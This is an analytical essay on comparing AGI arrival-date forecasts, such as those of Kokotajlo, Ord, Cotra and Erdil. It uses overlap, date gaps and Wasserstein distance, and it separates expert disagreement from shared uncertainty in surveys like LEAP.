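In the August 2026 forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, Halstead's version of the model gave about a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 80%. That ten-point change put his own 90th percentile at January 2050, about 15 years later than the model's.

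Similarly, in December 2025 Lifland adjusted the model's forecast of the same milestone because he judged it too early, according to the AI Futures Project. He moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. By August 2026 his median had moved earlier by two and a half years and his 90th percentile by more than fourteen, to October 2070. Some of that shift may reflect a change in the question, since the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and the team admits it had been unclear about this before.

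The tail of one person's forecast can differ between sources. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, while the early-2026 curve that Ord reproduced had 10% beyond about 2051. The four-point difference is small, but it determines whether his 90th percentile falls before or after 2050.

The most extreme dates are for superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for superintelligence was reportedly 2195 and Lifland's was 2165. Taken literally, Kokotajlo's tail extends 30 years further than Lifland's, even though Kokotajlo's median for AI matching top experts was earlier (December 2030, compared with January 2035).

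Those 30 years deserve little weight. The model produces its spread by running many simulations with different assumptions, and in some of them AI's rapid self-improvement stalls until more computing power is available. Those runs probably account for much of the late tail. The simulations also run into the 2050s and beyond, long after the evidence has stopped being informative. The model extrapolates from a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and its makers write that they "wouldn't dream of confidently extrapolating this trend for thirty years".

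Late dates also depend on events that have little to do with AI research, such as wars, and few forecasters have thought hard about the 22nd century. Adamczewski recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates of a forecast, which avoids the outermost part of the curve. For the tail itself, a probability is safer than a date. For example, "a 20% chance that it takes until after January 2035" uses a number Halstead chose, and it would change only slightly if he revised his forecast slightly.

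## Measuring the overlap and distance between two forecasts

An analyst can compare two full probability distributions for the same question by how much probability they place on the same dates, by the largest gap between their probabilities of AGI arriving by any one date, or by how many years separate them on average. The same two forecasts can look close on one measure and far apart on another, so it helps to work through all three for one pair.

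This example idealizes the forecasts of Kokotajlo and Ord. In March 2026, Ord put Kokotajlo's median four years away, while Ord's own was twelve years away. If the time until AGI is lognormal in both forecasts, with a log standard deviation of 1.3, Ord's distribution is Kokotajlo's stretched by a factor of three.

| Percentile | 4-year forecast | 12-year forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |
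| Median | 4 years | 12 years | 8 years |
| 90th | 21 years | 63 years | 42 years |

The likeness is rough, particularly for Ord, whose actual 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

### Overlap, date gaps and distance

Call the two densities f and g, and their cumulative curves F and G. Overlap is the area that lies under both densities at once. At each date one takes the lower of the two heights, then adds up the results:

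overlap = ∫ min( f(t), g(t) ) dt

The overlap between two forecasts is 0 when they have no dates in common and 1 when they are identical. One minus the overlap is the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one forecast into the other. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) defines this distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

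On a logarithmic time axis, the two lognormal curves become ordinary bell curves of equal width. Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, give a short formula for the overlap of two such curves. For medians m₁ and m₂ and a log standard deviation σ, it becomes

overlap = 2Φ( −|ln(m₂/m₁)| / 2σ )

The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, and dividing it by 2.6 gives 0.42. About 33.6% of a standard bell curve lies below −0.42, and doubling that gives an overlap of 67%. The overlap is the same on an ordinary time axis, because stretching or squeezing the axis doesn't change it.

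A guessing game can illustrate the 67% overlap. Someone flips a coin to choose one of the two forecasts, draws an arrival date from it at random and shows an observer only the date. The observer's best strategy is to guess the 4-year forecast for any date before about year 7 and the 12-year forecast for any later date. This strategy is right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. So if AGI arrives, its date will probably be weak evidence about which of two such forecasts was better.

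A date gap is the difference between the two cumulative curves at one date. Statisticians call the largest date gap the Kolmogorov metric. For this pair it is 33 percentage points, just before year 7, when the first forecaster gives a cumulative probability of 66% and the second gives 34%.

The Wasserstein distance is the whole area between the cumulative curves:

W = ∫ | F(t) − G(t) | dt

If the two cumulative curves are 30 percentage points apart for ten years, that adds three years to the area between them. This area also equals the average, over all percentiles, of the differences in the last column of the table, which is about 19 years. Because the second forecast is later at every percentile, the area is the difference between the two mean waits, 27.9 years for the second forecast and 9.3 for the first.

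On a logarithmic scale, the Wasserstein distance averages the ratios between the two forecasts' waiting times until AGI instead of the differences. Every percentile of the second forecast is three times as far in the future as the same percentile of the first, so the distance is a factor of 3.

### Why one date is enough to cap the overlap

The figure of 33 appears twice, as the total variation distance and as the largest date gap, and this is not a coincidence.

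Wherever f is higher than g, call the part above g the excess of f, and define the excess of g in the same way. Each density has a total area of 1 and they share the overlap, so each excess has an area of 1 minus the overlap. The shared part contributes equally to both cumulative curves, which leaves, for any date x,

F(x) − G(x) = (excess of f before x) − (excess of g before x)

The first term is at most 1 minus the overlap and the second can't be negative, so the difference is at most 1 minus the overlap. Swapping f and g gives the same limit when G is the higher curve.

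The gap reaches this limit if all of f's excess comes before x and all of g's comes after it. That happens when the densities cross exactly once, at x. In the model pair, they cross once, at the geometric mean of the two medians, √(4 × 12), or 6.9 years.

The definitions in *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) give a shorter proof of the same limit. Both measures are the largest difference in probability over some set of events. For the largest date gap, the set contains only events of the form "AGI arrives by date x". For total variation, it contains every event, including ones such as "AGI arrives in an even-numbered year". Adding events to the set can't reduce the largest difference, so the largest date gap can't exceed the total variation.

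Anyone who knows two forecasters' probabilities of AGI by a single date can put an upper limit on the overlap between their distributions without fitting any curves. For example, Kokotajlo's and Ord's probabilities of AGI arriving by about March 2031 differed by at least 30 percentage points, so their actual distributions overlap by at most 70%.

The cap can also reveal a bad fit. Kokotajlo's median was nearly five years away if one counts to the end of 2030, and using 5 instead of 4 in the formula gives an overlap of 74%, which is above the cap set by the two men's own figures. The 12-year curve gives a 25% chance by year 5, slightly more than Ord's 1 in 5, and such small misfits are enough to push the calculated overlap above the cap.

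Limits on overlap that don't require drawing curves are useful because the calculated overlap depends heavily on how the analyst draws them. Pastore and Calcagnì compare the exam scores of 22 male and 59 female students. Two bell curves fitted to the scores overlap by 91%, but curves that follow the uneven data more closely overlap by only 66%. Most AGI forecasters state only two or three points on their distributions, which constrain the curves even less.

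A small date gap doesn't guarantee a large overlap, though. Two lognormal forecasts can both have a median of ten years but log standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. The first then has an 80% interval of about 5 to 19 years, and the second of about 1.5 to 68 years. Their densities cross twice, since the broader forecast is higher at both ends and the narrower one is higher in the middle. The date gap is zero at the median and peaks at 24 points once on each side, in opposite directions. Total variation counts both peaks, for a total of 48 points, so the overlap is only 52%. That is less than the overlap between the modeled Kokotajlo and Ord forecasts, even though these two forecasts have the same median.

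Probabilities for several dates can lower the cap on the overlap. The dates divide the future into periods, and adding up the smaller of the two forecasters' probabilities for each period gives a total that the true overlap can't exceed.

### How a pair can be 67% the same and 19 years apart

The two forecasts can overlap by 67%, which sounds like broad agreement, and still be 19 years apart, which sounds like a serious dispute. Turning one forecast into the other leaves the shared 67% in place and moves only the remaining 33%, from before year 7 to after it. That 33% moves by an average of 57 years, so the average across the whole distribution is a third of 57, or 19 years.

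About half of the 19-year distance comes from the latest tenth of the probability, beyond each forecast's 90th percentile, and only a tenth comes from the earlier half of the probability. A planner concerned with the next decade would therefore learn little from the distance. Overlap has the opposite fault, since it doesn't reflect how far apart the unshared parts are.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the next table, the medians stay at 4 and 12 years, and only the forecasts' spreads change.

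| Log standard deviation | 80% interval of the 4-year forecast | Overlap | Largest date gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 to 8 years | 27% | 73 points | 9 years |
| 1.0 | 1 to 14 years | 58% | 42 points | 13 years |
| 1.3 | 1 to 21 years | 67% | 33 points | 19 years |

If the forecasters became less certain without changing their medians, their overlap could rise from 27% to 67%. The distance between their forecasts would double in years but stay the same on the logarithmic scale, where it is a factor of 3 in every row. When two broad forecasts overlap a lot, some of the overlap therefore comes from their breadth and would exist even if the forecasters didn't agree.

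It is hard to say what counts as a large overlap, but the survey results in the previous section give one point of comparison. Asking AI researchers for probabilities instead of years roughly doubled their median wait. Two curves with a log standard deviation of 1.3 and median waits that differ by a factor of two have an overlap of 79% and a largest date gap of 21 points. Two groups with the same opinions could therefore appear to overlap by only about 80% because they were asked in different ways. This makes an overlap of 67% look less alarming, at least when the forecasters answered different forms of the question.

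### The case for measuring in years

Economists have faced the same choice of measures, because central banks ask professional forecasters for whole distributions of inflation and growth. Cumings-Menon, Shin and Sill (2021), in *Measuring Disagreement in Probabilistic and Density Forecasts*, argue for measures based on the Wasserstein distance. They find the central distribution closest to everyone's forecasts and measure the group's disagreement as the average distance from it, or the average squared distance. If everyone gives a single number, these reduce to two measures already used for point forecasts, the average distance from the median and the variance, respectively.

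They prefer the Wasserstein distance mainly because it still measures how far apart forecasts are when they don't overlap. Suppose one person is certain that AGI will arrive during 2030 and another is certain that it will arrive during 2031. The forecasts' overlap is zero, and it stays zero if the second person changes to 2080, but the Wasserstein distance goes from 1 year to 50. Other popular measures, such as the Hellinger distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, wouldn't change either. Gibbs and Su describe two further drawbacks of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its value depends on which forecast comes first, and it can become infinite if one person gives zero probability to something the other considers possible.

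In a second example from Cumings-Menon and colleagues, doubling both forecasters' waits doubles the Wasserstein distance but leaves the Hellinger distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence unchanged. Overlap also stays the same. Forecasts with medians of 40 and 120 years, and the same log standard deviation as before, overlap as much as those with medians of 4 and 12, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 186 years instead of 19.

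Whether sensitivity to rescaling is an advantage is a matter of taste, as Cumings-Menon and colleagues say. They point out that a dissertation by Zanardo requires any good measure of disagreement to be unaffected by such rescaling. For AGI forecasts, there is a decent case on each side. Someone who thinks of the remaining work as an unknown multiple will see 4 years against 12 and 40 years against 120 as the same disagreement, but the two are very different for someone planning a career.

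Their main reason also matters less for AGI forecasts than for inflation forecasts, since nearly every published AGI curve has a long tail and few pairs have no overlap at all. A more useful advantage of the Wasserstein distance may be that it can handle forecasts that name only a single year. A single year has no overlap with any smooth curve, however close it is to the curve's peak, but its distance from the curve in years is easy to calculate.

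In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2018) used the Wasserstein distance to compare individual forecasters in a European Central Bank survey. If two distributions differ only in location, every percentile differs by the same amount, so the distance equals the difference between the medians. When the distance and the difference between the medians are not equal, the distributions must differ in shape. In the model pair, the medians are 8 years apart and the Wasserstein distance is 19 years. The extra 11 years come from the stretching.

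Rich and Tracy also checked how well disagreement between point forecasts predicts disagreement between whole distributions. Point disagreement explained 62–80% of the variation in distributional disagreement when the point forecasts were far apart, but only 4–20% when they were close together. They studied forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment one year ahead, so the percentages may not carry over to AGI, but the pattern probably does. Comparing medians is a tolerable guide to disagreement between forecasters who are decades apart, but a poor one for Halstead and Lifland, whose forecasts for the Automated Coder had similar medians and very different tails.

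### When "never" makes the distance infinite

Suppose one forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive eventually and another gives a 10% chance that it never will. Their cumulative curves level off at 100% and 90%, and the 10-point gap then adds ten years to the area between the curves every century. The Wasserstein distance, which equals this area, is therefore infinite, even if the forecasters give the same probabilities for every date in the next fifty years. Measuring time on a logarithmic scale doesn't help, because the area still grows without limit.

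The distance can stay finite if both forecasters give exactly the same probability to "never". This is rare in real forecasts, and a difference of one percentage point makes the distance infinite.

Very late dates cause a milder form of the same problem. Gibbs and Su give an example in which a tiny share of probability moves further away as it shrinks, and the distance never falls. In a forecast, moving 0.1% of the probability by a thousand years adds one year to the distance, as much as moving the whole forecast by one year.

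Economic surveys often have open-ended boxes at their edges, such as "growth of −1% or less", so economists have to assume a width for them. Cumings-Menon and colleagues gave them the same width as the other boxes. Another common choice is twice the usual width, which Rich and Tracy describe as ad hoc. The choice seldom matters in an ordinary year because few people put much probability in those boxes. But in early 2009, as the economy collapsed, many forecasters put most of their probability for growth in the lowest box, and Rich and Tracy dropped that survey's growth forecasts from their main analysis.

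The open-ended last box is always important in AGI forecasts. The LEAP panel's overall forecast puts 20% on "after 2100 or never". If an analyst assumes that this 20% falls around 2175 instead of 2125, the panel's distance from a much earlier forecast grows by ten years, and the analyst can't tell from the panelists' answers which assumption is better.

The usual remedy is to choose a cut-off date and treat everything later, including "never", as if it happened on that date. With a cut-off 75 years ahead, the distance between the modelled Kokotajlo and Ord forecasts falls from 19 years to 12.5, so a third of the original distance came from dates after about 2100. Reports have to give the cut-off with the result because the distance depends on it. Another option is to drop non-arrival from both forecasts and rescale them, but this hides a real disagreement if one person thinks "never" is likely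 and the other doesn't.

Overlap and date gaps don't need a remedy. To calculate overlap, one can treat "never" as an extra date and count the smaller of the two forecasts' probabilities for it. The limit on date gaps still applies.

### Did the 2023 forecasts have "a lot of overlap"?

Judging from a chart, Ord says in his essay for Forethought that the forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs "actually have a lot of overlap". Habryka published the forecasts in *AI Timelines* in November 2023, with a three-hour written debate that he moderated. Kokotajlo was then at OpenAI, Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Erdil at the research group Epoch.

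The published densities are pictures, which Habryka called very rough, especially in the tails. But the three also stated some numbers.

| | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 4 years | 13 years | 40 years |
| Chance of AGI by 2027 | 50% | 20% | 6% |

Cotra also gave about 25% for the remote-jobs milestone within three or four years, and about 15% for a world at least as slow as Erdil's median scenario. Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

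These figures limit how much the forecasts can overlap. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities of AGI by 2027 differed by 44 points, so their forecasts could overlap by at most 56%. Kokotajlo's and Cotra's differed by 25 or 30 points, depending on which of her figures one uses, so their forecasts could overlap by at most 75% or 70%. The later date gives a tighter limit for Cotra and Erdil. If "as slow as Erdil's median" means at least 40 years, she gave that 15% and he gave it 50%, so their forecasts could overlap by at most 65%. These limits are approximate because the 2027 figures were for "AGI", which the three did not define, and Erdil complained of the ambiguity.

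Estimating the overlap and distance requires a full curve for each forecast. Lognormal curves with the medians stated by Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo, and a shared log standard deviation of 1.4, come within about six percentage points of every other figure Cotra and Erdil gave. (For Cotra, the check uses a wait of four years for the first figure and 40 for the second.) Kokotajlo stated only a median, so the spread of his curve comes from the other two.

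| Pair | Cap from stated figures | Overlap of fitted curves | Largest date gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Cotra | 70–75% | 67% | 33 points, in 2031 | factor of 3.3, or 24 years |
| Cotra and Erdil | 65% | 69% | 31 points, in 2046 | factor of 3.1, or 72 years |
| Kokotajlo and Erdil | 56% | 41% | 59 points, in 2036 | factor of 10, or 96 years |

The fitted overlap for Cotra and Erdil is slightly above its cap because her fitted curve puts 21% on waits of more than 40 years, while she gave about 15%. The cap is the better figure if her remark is taken literally. The distances in years are not very reliable, since more than half of each comes from beyond the 90th percentiles, where Habryka warned against relying on the curves.

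The spread borrowed for Kokotajlo is probably too wide. During the debate he offered to explain why it was implausible for 2035 to pass without AGI unless something deliberately or violently slowed progress. The fitted curve gives a more than 20% chance that AGI takes over 12 years, which seems too high given that view, even allowing for a slowdown. A log standard deviation of 0.8 would lower that chance to about 8% and reduce his forecast's overlap to 55% with Cotra's and 28% with Erdil's.

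Ord's description therefore fits neighbouring forecasts fairly well. Cotra shared between half and two-thirds of her distribution with Kokotajlo, and about two-thirds with Erdil. The description doesn't fit the two forecasts furthest apart, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's. On the curves that give more overlap, they shared about two-fifths of their probability, which is also the area common to all three forecasts. By the middle of 2036, Kokotajlo's curve is at 80% and Erdil's is at 20%. Even without curves, the 2027 figures rule out an overlap of much more than half.

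Cotra thought her disagreement with Kokotajlo was small. She gave his scenario a 25% chance and he gave it 50%, a difference she described as one bit of evidence that one of them saw and the other didn't. It is closer to 1.6 bits, because going from 25% to 50% triples the odds, from 1:3 to 1:1. By the same measure, Kokotajlo's 50% and Erdil's 6% for AGI by 2027 are about 4 bits apart, since the odds differ by a factor of nearly 16. It would take several independent arguments to close that gap, while one good argument might close the gap between Cotra and Kokotajlo.

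### How the gap has changed since 2023

The three returned to the debate in comments on Habryka's page, apparently in early 2025. Erdil had reduced his median wait from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue and AI's mathematical ability had grown faster than he expected. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027. The distance between their medians had shrunk from 36 years to about 27, but their overlap had hardly changed, because Kokotajlo's date was now less than three years away and Erdil's wait was still about ten times as long. On a logarithmic scale, a forecaster who keeps the same date as time passes moves away from everyone with a later date, so Erdil was about as far from Kokotajlo as before, even after bringing his own date forward by about nine years.

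Cotra, meanwhile, had moved towards Kokotajlo. She said her timelines were now close to those of a commenter who put himself at the geometric mean of her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, a median wait of about seven years. If the spreads of their forecasts hadn't changed, her overlap with Kokotajlo had risen to about 75%.

The larger change came over the following year. By March 2026, when Ord wrote for Forethought, Kokotajlo's median had moved later to 2030 and Erdil's had moved earlier to 2045. Erdil's wait was then four to five times as long as Kokotajlo's, which gives an overlap of about 60% and a largest date gap of about 40 points. By these figures, Ord's phrase described the two men much better in 2026 than in 2023. This comparison is looser, though, because the two medians are for different milestones. Erdil's was for the full automation of remote work and was already about a year old.

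Kokotajlo's group has since moved its forecast earlier again, far enough that his own median may now be the end of 2027. If so, and if Erdil's median is still 2045, the same calculation gives an overlap of about 30%, lower than in 2023. This may well overstate their disagreement, because it compares a forecast made after the latest news with one made before it.

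## Separating disagreement from shared uncertainty

Overlap and distance compare forecasts two at a time. A panel of 300 people contains almost 45,000 pairs, so survey organisers usually combine everyone's answers into one curve. The simplest method is to average the members' probabilities for each date, which gives a pooled distribution. Drawing a date from this distribution is like picking a panel member at random and then drawing a date from that member's forecast.

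A wide pooled distribution can mean that individual forecasters are unsure or that they disagree with each other. For example, two panels of five forecasters might each consider five possible years for AGI: 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050. On the first panel, every member gives each year a 20% chance. On the second, each member is certain of a different year. Averaging produces the same pooled distribution for both panels, with 20% on each year, even though the first panel's forecasts are identical and the second panel's don't overlap.

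A newspaper could truthfully report that both panels expect AGI between 2030 and 2050. But members of the divided panel could learn a lot by comparing their reasons, since at most one of them is right, while members of the unsure panel have no disagreement to resolve and can only wait for new evidence.

Unlike the average, the median of the members' probabilities distinguishes the two panels. The median chance of AGI by 2035 is 40% on the unsure panel. On the divided panel, two members say 100% and three say 0%, so the median is 0%, and it jumps to 100% in 2040. The ESPAI answers about automating every occupation have clusters near 0% and 100%, so they are closer to the divided panel. Adamczewski recommends showing the range of the middle half of experts' answers alongside the combined curve, so that readers can see how much the experts disagree.

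### Splitting the variance

Statisticians measure the two ingredients with the law of total variance. Let T be the year of arrival, and let each panel member i have a forecast with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². If every member counts equally, the variance of the pooled distribution is

Var(T) = average of σᵢ² + variance of μᵢ

The average of σᵢ² is the within-forecaster uncertainty, and the variance of μᵢ is the between-forecaster disagreement. The two add up exactly to the total variance, whatever shape the curves have. The disagreement share is the variance of μᵢ divided by that total.

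Both imaginary panels have a pooled mean of 2040. The five forecast years are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10 years from that mean, so the pooled variance is the average of 100, 25, 0, 25 and 100, which is 50. On the unsure panel, every member has a mean of 2040 and a variance of 50, so the disagreement share is 0%. On the divided panel, every member is certain and the variance of the members' means is 50, so the share is 100%.

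Real panels fall in between. Suppose each of the five members gives 60% to a favourite year and 10% to each of the other four. This pulls everyone's mean halfway towards 2040, which divides the variance of the means by four. The disagreement share is then 25%, even though any two members' distributions overlap by only half.

### The split among LEAP's experts

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, calculated this split for the first three waves of the LEAP survey, which had a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. When a question asked for a quantity, experts usually gave the values they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's answers, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a floor and a ceiling, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for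 quantities with only one limit. They then averaged the curves, using the survey weights, and split the variance of that average.

Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance was within forecasters and 51% was between them. The questions were about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and none was about when AGI will arrive. The split varied somewhat from question to question.

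| Question | Year | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | 2027 and 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Sales of new US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs | 2027 and 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| The same | 2040 | 48% | 52% |

The fitted curves are a weak point because variance depends heavily on the tails, and the experts gave no estimates below their 25th percentile or above their 75th. But the raw answers lead to much the same conclusion. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, a width of 21 points. The median expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, a width of 19 points. So the spread among the experts' central estimates was about as wide as a typical expert's own uncertainty.

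The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, about 1.4 times as wide as the typical expert's range. This ratio is expected if half the variance comes from disagreement, because the pooled variance would then be double a typical expert's, and the square root of 2 is 1.41. Treating the pooled range as a typical expert's uncertainty therefore makes experts seem less sure than they are.

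On the future of work, experts disagreed more about 2030 than about 2025. The standard deviation of the pooled distribution rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while the within-forecaster share of the variance fell from 65% to 53%. This means typical individual uncertainty grew from about 5 points to 16, and disagreement from about 3 points to 15. The drug question doesn't follow this pattern, perhaps because its experts already disagreed so much about 2027.

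Some of the measured disagreement may come from forecasters misunderstanding the questions. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. If they had kept it, the formula would have counted those misreadings as disagreement about AI. Milder confusion on other questions would raise the between-forecaster share without anyone noticing.

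### How much overlap a 50/50 split leaves

A disagreement share can't be converted directly into an overlap, because panels with very different structures can have the same share. The conversion requires assumptions about each forecaster's curve and how the panel is arranged.

Suppose every forecast is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the panel consists of two equal camps whose curves are centred a distance d apart. Each camp's centre is d/2 from the panel's average, so the between-forecaster variance is d²/4. If this equals the within-forecaster variance σ², then d is 2σ. The overlap formula from the previous section, 2Φ(−d/2σ), then gives 2Φ(−1), or 32%. At the date midway between the two centres, the earlier camp would give an 84% chance that AGI had already arrived, and the later camp would give 16%.

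Now suppose instead that the centres of the members' curves themselves form a bell curve, with most people near the middle and a few at each end. Two members picked at random will usually be closer together than the camps were. For a disagreement share b, their average overlap is

1 − (2/π) arctan √( b / 2(1 − b) )

With b at one half, this is 61%.

| Disagreement share | Overlap of two equal camps | Average overlap of two random members of a bell-shaped panel |
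|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 85% |
| 25% | 56% | 75% |
| 50% | 32% | 61% |
| 75% | 8% | 44% |

If 90% of the panel agree exactly and 10% hold a much later view, a 50/50 split between disagreement and shared uncertainty requires the two groups to be 3.3 standard deviations apart. The two groups' forecasts overlap by only about 10%, but two random members' forecasts overlap by 84% on average, because both members usually belong to the majority.

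It therefore matters much whether LEAP's experts form camps. Murphy and colleagues found only small, rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, so any camps don't follow professional lines. Experts could still be divided over something else, such as whether current methods can lead to AGI. Unless they are, the 61% figure is probably the better translation of LEAP's average split.

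### Disagreement about the economy

Another survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), collected forecasts of the US economy in 2030 and 2050 from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for outcomes such as economic growth. They also gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI's capabilities in 2030, and forecast the economy under each. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

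This design separates two kinds of disagreement that an ordinary growth forecast combines. One person may expect slow growth because they expect AI to progress slowly, and another because they think even very capable AI would have little effect on the economy.

Karger and colleagues fitted normal curves to each person's overall forecast and to the person's forecast for the rapid scenario. They then worked out what the person must expect if AI progress is not rapid. With Y for the outcome, I for a forecaster picked at random and R for whether AI progress is rapid, they split the variance into four parts:

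Var(Y) = E[ Var(Y | R, I) ] + E[ Var( E[Y | R, I] | R ) ] + E[ Var( E[Y | R] | I ) ] + Var( E[ E[Y | R] | I ] )

The table lists the four parts in the same order and gives results for all experts (everyone except the superforecasters and the public).

| Part of the variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 79.1% | 44.7% |
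| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 15.5% | 51.5% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The two rows about disagreement add up to 16% for growth in 2030 and 52% for participation in 2050. The survey also covered household income, unemployment and wealth inequality. On all five outcomes, the disagreement share was higher for 2050 (19% to 52%) than for 2030 (9% to 16%).

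One plausible reason is that forecasters all start from the same recent data when forecasting 2030 and accept that recessions and other shocks are hard to predict, whereas by 2050 their theories about AI lead them to different conclusions. The share due to disagreement also varied by group. For participation in 2050, it was 62% among people in the AI industry and AI policy but 26% among superforecasters.

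LEAP's average of 51% is well above most of these results, though the two surveys aren't strictly comparable because Karger and colleagues asked for different percentiles and fitted different curves. They also left out between 6% of the economists' forecasts and 30% of the AI experts', depending on the outcome. Still, GDP growth has a long record for forecasters to agree on, while AI-discovered drugs have almost none, and AGI is more like the drugs in this respect.

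### Why a small share can hide a large disagreement

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. If experts agreed about the pace of progress, their AGI forecasts should be close together. But an example from the same paper shows that the variance split doesn't establish such agreement.

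The example has two imaginary people forecasting GDP growth in 2030.

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Expected growth if rapid | Expected growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

A thinks an economic boom has a 40% chance and B thinks 10%, which most readers would call a large disagreement. But disagreement makes up only about 14% of the total variance under the four-part split, and even less under the simpler formula at the start of this section.

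The simpler formula uses the overall means. A's is 40% of 8.0 plus 60% of 2.0, or 4.4, and B's is 10% of 6.0 plus 90% of 2.4, or about 2.8. Each is 0.82 from the average of the two, so the between-forecaster variance is 0.82 squared, or 0.67. A's own variance is 9.2, because A thinks growth could well be either 2% or 8%, and B's is 1.6. These average 5.4, so the total variance is about 6.05, and the between-forecaster variance is 11% of it.

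The four-part split gives the higher figure because it counts disagreements that cancel out in the overall means. A expects more growth than B if AI progress is rapid, but less if it isn't.

The share is so low partly because disagreement enters the formula as a square. For a yes-or-no event, such as AGI arriving by 2035, two forecasters who give probabilities p and q have a disagreement share of

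( (p − q) / 2 )² / ( m(1 − m) )

where m is the average of p and q.

| The two probabilities | Disagreement share |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 4% |
| 70% and 30% | 16% |
| 85% and 15% | 49% |
| 95% and 5% | 81% |

By this measure, the 16% for growth in 2030 is equivalent to one person giving an event a 70% chance and another giving it 30%. LEAP's 51% is equivalent to chances of about 85% and 15%.

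Larger panels have the same problem. If a panel's answers to a yes-or-no question are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the disagreement share is only a third. LEAP's answers came close to this spread when Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. It is hard to conclude from these answers that the experts mostly agree.

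The 0.4% figure for disagreement about AI progress is also small because the median expert expects rapid progress to make only about one percentage point of difference to growth in 2030, with forecasts of 3.5% if progress is rapid and 2.5% overall. Even strong disagreement about the probability of rapid progress would therefore hardly change anyone's growth forecast. The figure shows that disagreement about the pace of AI explains little of the variation in experts' growth forecasts, not that experts agree about the pace.

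### The split for AGI dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the LEAP question on AGI doesn't separate disagreement among experts from the uncertainty they share. But the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, were 26 years apart. If the AGI question resembled LEAP's average question, the middle half of the experts' median years would also span roughly 26 years, and the middle half of the pooled distribution would span about 37.

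In the 2023 debate between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, the forecasters' median waits for AGI were 4, 13 and 40 years. Their fitted curves shared a log standard deviation of 1.4, so the within-forecaster variance is 1.4 squared, or 1.96. The logarithms of the three medians are 1.39, 2.56 and 3.69, and their variance is 0.88. Disagreement therefore makes up 0.88 of the total variance of 2.84, or roughly 31%.

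Measuring the same three curves in ordinary years reduces disagreement's share of the variance from 31% to 6%, even though the forecasts themselves haven't changed. Erdil's own uncertainty supplies more than four-fifths of the total, because his curve has a tail that stretches for centuries and variance squares each distance from the mean.

Neither figure reflects how far apart Kokotajlo and Erdil were, since their fitted curves overlapped by only about two-fifths. On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the disagreement was equivalent to a factor of 2.6 in the waiting time, and that of each person's own uncertainty was equivalent to a factor of 4. These two standard deviations are more informative than the share.

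The eight Samotsvety forecasters of January 2023 were much closer together. Their medians ranged from 2034 to 2060, about 11 to 37 years away, and most of their individual distributions were about as wide as those in the debate. Even if half of them had held the earliest median and half the latest, disagreement would have accounted for only about 16% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. They all belonged to one forecasting group, so they are poor evidence about AI experts in general.

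If a forecast gives some probability to "never", the analyst again has to choose a cut-off date or ask a yes-or-no question about a particular date. For AGI by 2027, the debaters gave 50%, 20% and 6%, which makes the disagreement share 18%. This figure requires no fitted curve or assumption about the tail, but it applies only to that date.

### Inferring uncertainty from disagreement

The spread of forecasters' central estimates can be a poor measure of their uncertainty. Under the law of total variance, it captures only the variance between forecasters, not the variance within each forecaster's own distribution. If everyone fears the same unpredictable shock, their uncertainty rises while their central estimates stay close together. Economists have been tempted to use this measure because surveys of economic forecasters have often asked for a single number.

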